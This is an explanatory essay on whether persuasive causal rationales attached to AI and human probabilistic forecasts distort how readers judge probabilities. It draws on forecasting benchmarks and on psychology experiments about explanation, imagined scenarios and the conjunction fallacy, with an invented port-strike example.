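# Do machine-written causal stories distort how people read probabilistic forecasts?

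## What would it mean for a story to distort a forecast?

A probabilistic forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Most such forecasts come with a rationale, the written reasons for the number. The rationale is often a causal story, an account of how one event leads to the next until the outcome occurs. Psychologists have studied how these stories affect judgment since the 1970s, and their experiments have usually found that people judge an outcome more probable after explaining it, which is called the explanation effect. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write both the numbers and the stories, cheaply and in large quantities. A reader who sees a good forecast with a persuasive story may come away with a less accurate estimate than the forecast itself.

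### One question and its score

In an invented example, an importer asks whether dockworkers at Port Ellery will strike before 30 June 2027, and a forecaster answers 30%. The forecaster briefly explains that the dockworkers' contract lapses on 31 March, that they struck in two of the last eleven contract rounds, and that the union's members voted in January to authorise a strike. A story follows, in which the employers hold out for automated cranes, talks run past the deadline, the union calls a strike, and the terminals close within days.

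No single outcome can show that a 30% forecast was right or wrong, but the importer can check a long run of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time, the events she puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and so on. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowd forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

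Someone who answered 18% (two in eleven) before every contract round at Port Ellery might be well calibrated for decades without ever helping the importer tell years with a high strike risk from years with a low one. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell those years apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the dockworkers strike and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if they stay at work. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and LSE's *Who is the better forecaster, humans or generative AI?* (2023) uses that constant 50% as its no-information benchmark.

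### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The importer could put the question to a machine. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave him an answer of 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources. The reasons formed a chain of obstacles: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project aiming to end them has a tight timetable, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and the country does not count colds well enough to confirm a halving. A rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, one of the people the psychologist Philip Tetlock picked out for their unusually good records, said 5 to 10%. Nobody will know who was right until 2040, but the text is still fluent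 and specific. A story can distort a forecast in either direction, and this one works against the event, so a reader carried along by it would end up below 7%.

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the differences could easily have arisen by chance. This does not show that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, and the Institute called the results more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

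Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by the autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. An ordinary person averaged 62.8. The index is a rescaled Brier score, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters and the best AI therefore both typically missed by about 31 percentage points.

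Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also suspects that some systems mostly repeat the prediction-market prices that the benchmark supplies for half its questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against those prices and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After a correction for multiple testing, none demonstrably beat it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so this doesn't invalidate their comparison with the machines, but the comparison partly measures skill at using a price.

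Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters each season to answer the same questions as the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of top bots trailed the professionals by 20.03 points per question. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

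Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that they held first place and five of the top ten on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but he still likened such results to exhibition matches. The Economist reported in September that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites that report on the Cup, together with ForecastBench, to support the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence is stronger for "equal" than for "beat", and the claim covers only questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems markedly worse at conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?),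 and nobody has yet published a test of how well they forecast causes. Both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Among their misses, Alexander lists a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

A reader who strays from a poor forecaster's number loses little accuracy and may even gain some. But if the number is about as good as the best humans can offer, an amateur who moves away from it without new information will, on average, end up with a less accurate one.

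### When a reader should move

Suppose the importer has read the 30% forecast and its rationale. She can repeat the forecaster's figure correctly, but her own probability of a strike, the one she would bet on, is 45%. The difference could mean that the story distorted her judgment or that she learned something from it.

From here on, distortion means a change in the reader's probability that the information in the rationale does not justify. Whether a change is justified depends on what the forecaster has already included in the 30%. Suppose she started from the record of two strikes in eleven rounds, which is 18%, or odds of 2 to 9. She then judged that a January strike vote is 1.93 times as common in years that end in a strike as in years that do not, so she multiplied the odds by 1.93 and got 30%. If the importer accepts this figure, then reads about the vote, finds it alarming and raises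 the odds by the same factor again, she counts the vote a second time and arrives at 45%.

A reader who trusts a forecast should not change her estimate further after reading the reasons for it if the number already reflects them, but some change is right if the reasons contain evidence she can weigh independently.

That could happen in several ways at Port Ellery. The importer might read in the rationale that talks resume in February, but know from a supplier that the employers have just cancelled them. She might notice that the forecaster has the wrong expiry date for the contract. Or she may not have fully trusted the forecaster. If her own estimate was 15% and the bare number moved her only to 20%, a rationale with facts new to her could properly take her closer to 30%. Going past 30% is harder to defend, because she would need something the forecaster lacked or misjudged, and a vivid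 account of closed terminals doesn't give her that.

An experiment that gives two groups the same probability, but explains the reasons for it to only one, measures the effect of the explanation. To show that the explanation distorts how people read the forecast, the experimenter also has to know what information the probability already reflected, or compare both groups' answers with what eventually happened.

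It can be hard to tell what went into the probability in a machine-made forecast. Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, a short scenario ending in No, another ending in Yes, and then a rationale, before giving a probability. This reasoning covers both sides and appears to produce the probability, but many systems then process that number further. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, found that 86% of the winning bot makers in a fall 2025 survey combined several forecasts into one. It also recommends Platt scaling, which uses a formula fitted to past results to correct a forecaster's habitual over- or underconfidence after the reasoning is finished.

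Suppose five runs on the Port Ellery question give 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, and the system publishes the median, 30%, with the text of the 40% run beneath it. If the importer moves towards 40% after reading that text, she gives too little weight to the other four runs, which the median already takes into account. A published number can also rest on something the story barely discusses. Good Judgment points to an AI forecast of a Federal Reserve decision in which the system, according to its own rationale, had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The economic reasoning in such a rationale may be sensible but have had little effect on the figure. In both cases, a reader without evidence of her own has, if anything, more reason not to adjust the published number.

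Rationales can still be useful, since a decision-maker may need to know why something is likely and what would change it. But the quality of the prose doesn't show whether to adjust the forecast. Harford remarks that experts and language models "share a talent for plausible self-justification".

### Probability, confidence and alternatives

A change in the probability that readers report is the easiest effect to measure, because an experimenter only has to ask them for it. A story can also do harm without changing that probability.

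One way is by giving readers false confidence. The importer still answers 30%, but the range she thinks a well-informed person could give has narrowed from 15%–50% before reading to 25%–35% after, and nothing in the text justifies the change. She is likely to stop looking for news and to react too little when some arrives. To detect this, a researcher has to ask people how sure they are, or what range they would allow, and check whether greater confidence comes with greater accuracy.

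A story could also distort a forecast by leading the reader to consider fewer alternatives. The strike is the focal outcome, the one that the question and the story are about. But the employers could also lock the dockworkers out, a storm could damage the cranes, or the two sides could sign a contract in February. A reader focused on the strike may give it a sensible 30% and never think of the lockout. Asking her for the probability of a strike would not reveal this problem, but asking her to list what else could happen might.

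These effects can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. An experiment that finds no change in the average probability does not rule out the other two.

### What a misreading costs

Suppose that 30% is sound, in the sense that strikes really do follow in 30% of such situations. A reader who keeps to 30% then has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the story takes her to 45%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.3025 + 0.7 × 0.2025 = 0.2325. More generally, for a true probability p and a reader's probability q,

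expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The rest is the penalty for the misreading, which equals the square of the shift: 0.0225 for 15 points, 0.01 for 10 and 0.0025 for 5. A 15-point misreading therefore loses more than half of the 0.04 by which the sound forecast beat answering 50%. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model then on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. A reader who misread every forecast by 15 points would lose slightly more accuracy than that gap.

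For decisions, a shift in the forecast matters only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a strike would cost the importer $10 million, and she can avoid the whole loss by booking space through another port for $2 million. Booking pays when the probability of a strike is above 20%, because the expected loss is then more than $2 million. If a story raises her estimate from a sound 30% to 45%, she books either way, so the distortion costs her nothing. If it raises her estimate from a sound 15% to 25%, the shift is smaller, but it leads her to book. She spends $2 million when waiting had an expected cost of $1.5 million, so she loses half a million dollars on average. A reassuring story can cost her the same amount. If it lowers her estimate from a sound 25% to 15%, she waits, at an expected cost of $2.5 million, when she could have booked for $2 million.

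An importer can lose as much by neglecting alternatives, even if she judges the chance of a strike correctly. If there is a 15% chance of a strike and a 10% chance that the employers lock the dockworkers out instead, with the same $10 million loss, the chance of a closure is 25% and she should book. If she has read only about the strike, she considers only the 15% and does not book.

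## Does explaining an outcome make people judge it likelier?

In the oldest experiments on the explanation effect, participants worked out for themselves how an outcome could come about, then judged how likely it was. A human forecaster does much the same when she writes a rationale before settling on a number, whereas the importer at Port Ellery reads a story that someone else has written.

### Explaining, imagining and merely naming an outcome

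Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz published the first demonstration of this effect in 1977. They gave participants detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme. Although participants knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it judged it more likely, as Hirt and Markman (1995) recount in *Multiple Explanation*.

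Writing the explanation gave participants no new facts about the patient, though it could have helped them use the facts they had. Someone asked to explain a suicide may notice a sign of despair that she missed on first reading, and it is reasonable to count it. But the researchers chose which event she explained. If they had assigned her a different one, she would have reread the same pages and found signs of public spirit. A careful judge who had searched only for signs of despair would give them less weight for that reason, and the participants evidently did not discount them enough.

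Sherman, Skov, Hervitz and Stock found the same pattern in 1981 when the outcome concerned the participants themselves. People who explained how they might succeed at a coming anagram task thought success more likely. Hirt and Markman list this study among several in which explaining an outcome also changed what people went on to do. If explaining success makes a person try harder, her higher estimate may be partly right, so this result is harder to class as a distortion. The importer's explanation can't affect the outcome at Port Ellery in this way, because the dockworkers don't know what the importer has imagined.

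Imagining an outcome, without explaining it, may be enough to make people judge it likelier. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll also asked some students to explain the victory they had imagined, and their forecasts were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. Because the two groups imagined opposite results, the difference between their forecasts doesn't show how far imagining a victory moved either group.

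In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, one of the prestigious matches that follow the regular season. Their predictions of the team's record for the season showed no such effect. This difference between two closely related questions is a reason to be wary of any experiment that asks only one.

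Merely naming an outcome seems to raise its judged probability. In *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (2006), Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork showed 30 Hebrew-speaking undergraduates 45 pairs of words. For each pair, the students estimated what percentage of people would say the second word if they were shown the first and asked for the first word that came to mind. Their estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average was 9.4%, and every student's average estimate was too high. The students overestimated by 8.4 points when nobody in the published norms had given the second word, but by 57.7 points for weakly related pairs, where about 4% of people give it.

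Guessing a stranger's first word differs greatly from forecasting a strike, so errors that large may not occur in forecasts. The direction of the errors still matters for interpreting the other experiments. Experimenters also have to ask the control group about the focal outcome, and the question alone may have raised that group's estimates. If so, the difference between explainers and controls understates the explainers' error.

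### Keeping a theory after losing the evidence

The most complete figures come from two experiments about firefighters in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980). They followed a 1975 study in which researchers told participants they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fakes, then revealed that the scores were made up. Participants still rated themselves in line with those scores. The 1980 experiments tested whether people would cling to a general theory in the same way, and whether explaining the theory made them cling to it more.

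They gave Stanford undergraduates files on two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky and a cautious choice. The successful firefighter took risks in half the students' files and was cautious in the rest. In the first experiment, which had 70 students, everyone who saw the files also wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk-taking and success. Students typically wrote either that firefighters must be willing to take necessary risks or that foolhardy and impulsive firefighters do badly. The researchers then told two thirds of them that the evidence was bogus, that chance had decided which version they received, and that the experimenters did not know the true relationship.

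Finally, the students anonymously estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would make the risky choice. The first percentage minus the second measures how strongly a student associated risk-taking with success. The difference was 25.5 points in a control group of ten who had no information about which firefighter succeeded. It was 36.0 among students who had explained the value of risk and then learned that their evidence was worthless, and −1.3 among those who had explained the value of caution.

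The two groups therefore differed by 37 points because of files that both knew to be uninformative. Among students who were never told the files were bogus, the gap was 66 points, so it was more than two fifths smaller among those who were told. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the theories survived "virtually intact", since the drop on their combined measure was not statistically significant. But with groups of ten and twenty, a real drop can easily fail to reach significance.

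This experiment could not show that explaining was the cause, because every student with a file had written an explanation. The second experiment, with 60 students in the analysis, included some who had not explained anything before learning that the files were fictitious. The table gives the difference between students who read about a successful risk-taker and those who read about a successful cautious man.

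| Measure | Students still trusted the files | Files withdrawn after students explained them | Files withdrawn, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices by firefighters in general (points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Risky choices on five new dilemmas (points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions for four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

On the first measure, students who had explained the relationship kept two thirds of the gap, while those who had not explained it kept about half. Explaining made a significant difference across the three measures combined, F(1, 54) = 7.86. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36, which most psychologists would call a moderate effect.

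On the first measure alone, the difference between students who had written an explanation and those who had not was not significant, and it came entirely from students whose files favoured caution. They ended at −35.3 with an explanation and −14.0 without one, whereas students whose files favoured risk ended at 39.0 with one and 39.5 without. The control group in the first experiment had leaned towards risk without any prompting, so perhaps students needed no explanation to keep believing the theory that favoured it.

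The students who weren't asked to explain anything still kept much of their belief on most measures. They may have made up an explanation privately, as people often do when they learn a surprising fact.

The content of the explanations also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, some students who misunderstood the task and merely restated how the two files illustrated the relationship held on to the theory less firmly than students who offered a general cause. In the second experiment, where half as many students wrote explanations before the files were withdrawn, the correlation was in the same direction but not significant. The correlation may also arise because students who already find a theory plausible can more easily think of a cause for it.

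In discussions afterwards, the students could all describe the retraction accurately, and none voiced any suspicion that it was false, so disbelief in the retraction does not explain the results. They thought the relationship was true whatever the status of the files. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

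Anderson and colleagues concede that any one student may have been reasonable to keep her belief after learning that the cases were fake. Reading two weak cases can remind a person of a real mechanism, or of better evidence she already had, and she need not forget it when the cases are discredited. But chance alone decided which direction each student was pushed, and the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than people first supposed. This design lets experimenters measure distortion even though they seldom know the right answer. They can push similar people in opposite directions with material that has no bearing on the truth, then measure how far apart those people's beliefs remain.

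The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 study in which Anderson found that people remained more confident in theories a week after explaining them.

### Experts and their scenarios

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives reason to doubt that people who know a subject well are harder to sway than undergraduates, who know little about firefighting. The book covers almost 20 years of forecasts by political and economic experts, who typically had a doctorate and a dozen years' experience. Tetlock also had some of them do the kind of scenario exercises that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence.

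Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. When he asked the simple question, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should for outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case. He then split the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist success at elections, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for a probability for each. The total rose to 1.58 on average.

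The importer could make the same mistake even if every number she writes down looks reasonable. Suppose she starts with 30% for a strike and 70% for no strike. She then thinks of three ways a strike might begin, and gives 18% to a dispute mainly about automated cranes, 15% to one about pay and 12% to one about pensions, which adds up to 45%. She also thinks of two ways to avoid a strike, and gives 45% to an early deal and 30% to an extension of the old contract. Her total is now 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but leaves a strike at 37.5%. This is higher than her original 30% because she imagined more ways for a strike to happen than to be avoided, and the strike side grew by a larger proportion.

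Tetlock's experts had to make a similar correction, and some did it badly. He places experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who combine many smaller and often conflicting ideas. Foxes forecast better on ordinary questions, but the probabilities they gave to scenarios about Canada added up to 2.09. Collins reports that after foxes adjusted their figures to total 1.0, they tended not to return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts once they saw the error, LeCompte writes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*.

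Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes a companion exercise on the Japanese economy, in which the foxes who specialised in a topic were the most affected. LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario raised probability estimates more among experts than among "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for well-informed professionals forecasting outside their own field. Estimates also rose more for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and extra detail strengthened the effect.

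A specialist presumably has more material for building a story, and a fox is more willing to take an odd one seriously. Hedgehogs were protected by the same stubbornness that made them poor forecasters. Their resistance fits with an earlier paper by Tetlock and Lebow. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* found that experts with strong theoretical commitments and a liking for firm explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently.

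The experts' totals are better evidence of distortion than their loss of accuracy. If probabilities add up to 2.09, at least one must be wrong, whatever happens next. Accuracy depends on how events turn out, and these exercises covered only a few events. Bet On It points out that experts raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. But Quebec's separatists lost the October 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and a slightly different vote might have made the same experts look right. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

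The exercises may also have helped people notice possibilities they had missed, a benefit that neither the totals nor the accuracy scores measure. An importer who has thought only about a strike could discover the lockout by listing scenarios, even if she then gives it too high a probability. Tetlock did not give up on the method, and in *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with explicit judgments of how likely each one is.

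### When the effect reverses, and how large it is

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to imagine. In 1985 Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds asked students to imagine catching a disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as aches and tiredness, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar illness made students think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine the obscure one made them think they were less likely to. Similarly, a forecaster who gets stuck writing out how a strike would start may lower her estimate just because she got stuck, even though many events that were hard to narrate in advance have happened.

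The direction of the explanation effect is better established than its size. Anderson and colleagues had ten students in most of their groups, all from one university. Two groups of ten, compared on their own, must differ by about 0.94 standard deviations to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance, which is a very large difference for psychology. If the true effect is smaller, experiments of that size will usually miss it, and those that detect it will overestimate it by chance. Journals have long preferred to publish experiments that detect an effect, so the published estimates may be too large.

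In 1995 Hirt and Markman called the effect robust, citing similar results on elections, sporting events, social theories and people's expectations of themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain so many results in the same direction, but many of the studies came from a small circle of researchers, including several by Ross, Lepper and Anderson and several more by Sherman and Hirt. More recently Tešić and Hahn wrote that research has "consistently shown" that explaining an event increases confidence in it, but the work they cite dates from 1991 to 2006, so their statement is not new evidence. Measuring how many percentage points an explanation typically adds to a forecast would require samples of several hundred people and an analysis fixed in advance. The firefighter experiments are too small to provide that estimate, and they measured belief in a theory, not the judged probability of an event.

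## Does reading a ready-made story have the same effect?

Someone who writes an explanation chooses its steps and notices how hard they were to find. A reader like the importer gets the steps ready-made, which may make them more convincing, but she can also ask why the writer chose them. A story could therefore sway its readers either more or less than its writer.

Few researchers have directly compared reading an explanation with writing one. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2011 study by Maguire and colleagues about surprising events, such as oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. The event surprised people less when the researchers supplied a plausible reason (a power cut had stopped the alarm) than when people had to think of one themselves. Wong (1995) found that explanations made the results of studies on teaching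 seem more obvious, even though some of the results she presented were the opposite of the real ones. But finding an event unsurprising or a result obvious is not the same as judging it probable.

Munnich and colleagues came closer to measuring probability. They described four psychology studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 students. One group read each study's result with an explanation. A second group knew the result was real and explained it themselves, and a third explained it as a possibility. Everyone then explained how the study could have come out differently and rated how likely a repeat of the study was to produce the real result. Among the online workers, the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the four studies. Among the students, they differed significantly on one study, where the second group gave the highest ratings.

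The researchers saw little evidence in this that supplied explanations bias people. However, every participant had either read or written an explanation, so the experiments don't show what people would have thought without one. Explaining a different result just before the rating may also have cancelled an effect, as the researchers suspect.

### When a chain of events seems likelier than its last link

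*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, contains the best-known evidence that a written story can raise people's probability estimates. It concerns the rule that two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the employers at Port Ellery hold out for automated cranes, a 60% chance that talks then run past the deadline, and a 50% chance that a strike follows. The whole story has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 18%. Suppose also that the chance of a strike for any reason, including pay or pensions, is 30%. People who judge the story more likely than the strike commit the conjunction fallacy.

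In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian undergraduates and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. Half of each sample saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
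|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The students answered the flood question, and the forecasters answered the one about diplomatic relations. The forecasters' typical estimate was more than three times as high when the question mentioned an invasion, but the difference was only a third of a percentage point.

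Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted herself. But the two averages can't both be right, since a flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood. It is harder to tell which average was wrong. The longer question may have reminded a forecaster of Poland when she hadn't considered it, and she would then have been right to raise her estimate of a suspension. In that case, part of the error was in the estimates of people who read the shorter question and didn't think of Poland. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates were inconsistent, but it doesn't show how much of the gap was distortion in the sense used here.

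Tversky and Kahneman showed that the causal link matters. They told 115 students that a survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. About 58% chose the combination. When the question was changed so that one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55, the figure fell to 29%.

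A motive had a similar effect on judgments about a crime. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% among students whose version added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. From several similar problems, they concluded that a motive raises the judged probability of an act when it is plausible, fairly likely in itself, and not something the reader would have thought of at once. A detailed rationale can easily supply such causes.

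### How much of the fallacy is wording?

A long-standing objection is that participants understood the questions differently from the researchers. If a questionnaire lists "a suspension" beside "an invasion and a suspension", a reader could reasonably take the shorter item to mean a suspension without an invasion. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this misunderstanding can't explain the forecasters' answers, because none of them saw both items.

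Conversational habits could still have contributed to the errors. People usually mention a cause because it matters, so a forecaster who reads about an invasion of Poland may estimate how likely a suspension would be if Poland were invaded. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading by asking 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, yet 65% of the students made it higher, putting it at 45% on average. When another group was asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%, so the students who made the error had not simply answered that question instead. But a mixture of students who did and students who didn't could also average 45%, so misreading may account for some of the errors.

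Another conversational explanation is that people prefer the more informative statement because a good answer has to be worth hearing as well as true. Tversky and Kahneman thought this might encourage the error but doubted it was the main cause, because people also made the error when choosing bets. They asked 59 people to choose between two sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and the other added a green at the end. The longer sequence was the preferred bet for 63% of them, even though anyone who rolls it has already rolled the shorter one.

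The form of the question made a large difference in the health survey. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one, only 25% of students made the error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other.

The fallacy is common but not inevitable. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it and warned against treating the error rates as typical. The improvement with counts came from people who answered both questions and could compare them, but the importer reads one story about one strike, and nothing prompts her to compare it with strikes the story doesn't describe.

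### Details that carry no information

Stories can also push probabilities towards the middle. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 379 participants a story about thefts in a small town, with two suspects. Over ten rounds, the participants received clues and stated the probability that each man was guilty. They knew that a clue had a 45% chance of naming the thief, 30% of naming the innocent man, and 25% of naming neither. A clue that named neither man was equally likely whoever was guilty, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate.

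After such a clue, participants changed their estimates by an average of 14.2 percentage points. Others read the same story but, instead of the empty clue, saw a message saying there was no new information. They changed their estimates by 5.1 points. A third group, given the same problem in terms of coloured balls drawn from urns, changed theirs by 10.3 points after an uninformative white ball. Many who read the story went back to exactly 50%, sometimes after strong evidence against one suspect. When the next real clue came, they generally updated from 50%, as if they had discarded the earlier evidence.

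This experiment measures distortion in probability directly, because the researchers knew that the correct change was zero. It also suggests that the empty details did more harm than the story itself, since people who read the story without them changed their estimates least. At Port Ellery, a paragraph on the history of the cranes might move the importer from 30% towards 50%, and a similar paragraph might lower an 80% forecast. However, 50% was a natural default in a puzzle with two equally suspicious men. For a strike, she might default to another number, such as the 18% rate from past contract rounds.

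### The order of evidence in a trial

OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had people reach a verdict from a long list of evidence and changed the order of the statements. Some versions followed the sequence of events in the prosecution's or the defence's story. Others presented the evidence one witness at a time, much as in the original trial. Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* concludes that the side whose evidence is closer to narrative order has an advantage with jurors.

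The order of the evidence added no facts about the crime, so it gave jurors no good reason to change their verdicts. It may have helped them understand one side's case, but it made the other side's harder to follow. A forecast's rationale could create the same imbalance if it described the steps leading to a strike in sequence but listed the reasons a strike might not happen as scattered points.

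These results concern verdicts, so they don't show how far anyone's probability moved. As with the importer's decision to book, whether a shift in probability changes a juror's verdict depends on how close she was to her threshold as well as on the size of the shift. Hastie and Pennington also note that they worked mainly with typical criminal cases and did not study ones that provoke strong emotion or prejudice.

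In an earlier experiment, people remembered more of the statements that belonged to the story behind their verdict, which was the prosecution's if they voted guilty and the defence's if they voted not guilty. They also claimed to remember statements that followed from that story but that nobody had presented. The memories could have led to the verdicts or resulted from them. Either way, the importer may later remember reading something about the dock dispute that she only inferred from the story.

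### Forecasters with scenarios in front of them

Businesses often give forecasters a best-case and a worst-case scenario to encourage them to take uncertainty more seriously. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this with 68 business students. Each student saw 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, forecast demand in week 21, and decided how many units of each to make. Some saw only the figures, while others also read two scenarios for each product. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described good reviews and favourable economic conditions, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

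The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those with mildly worded scenarios missed by 24.3 and those with strongly worded ones by 23.4. Standard forecasting software, using the same figures, missed by 10.7.

The scenarios made students react more strongly to the latest week but did not make their forecasts too high or too low overall. In the less noisy series, for every 10 units the latest week was above the product's average, students without scenarios raised their forecasts by about 11 units and students with scenarios by about 15. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to the scenario that fitted the latest figure and discounted the other, though the study did not measure attention.

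The students' mistake was understandable, because they had no way of knowing that demand was only noise around a fixed level, and a bad week would be evidence of a supplier dispute if one really had begun. The experiment shows that scenarios make forecasts worse when they describe changes that aren't happening, but not that a true report of a supplier dispute would have done the same.

Students given scenarios also made worse production decisions. Each student had 750 units of capacity to divide among the six products, and the best plan would have sold 696 units on average. Students without scenarios chose plans that would sell an average of 665, compared with 628 for those given mild scenarios and 643 for those given strong ones. When the researchers replaced each student's forecasts with the software's but kept the rest of the student's reasoning, the groups no longer differed significantly.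 This suggests that the worse forecasts caused the worse decisions.

These are point forecasts, single best guesses of a quantity. The researchers also asked for one probability, the chance that demand would fall within 5% of the guess. Nearly every answer was too confident, and the scenarios didn't correct this or make it significantly worse. The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

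In a companion paper by Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants made a different kind of point forecast, predicting product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a particular scenario came true. When they had also seen the opposite scenario, they were more confident and made more extreme predictions, higher for the best case and lower for the worst. A worst-case scenario gives no information about what would happen in the best case, so seeing it should not have changed that prediction.

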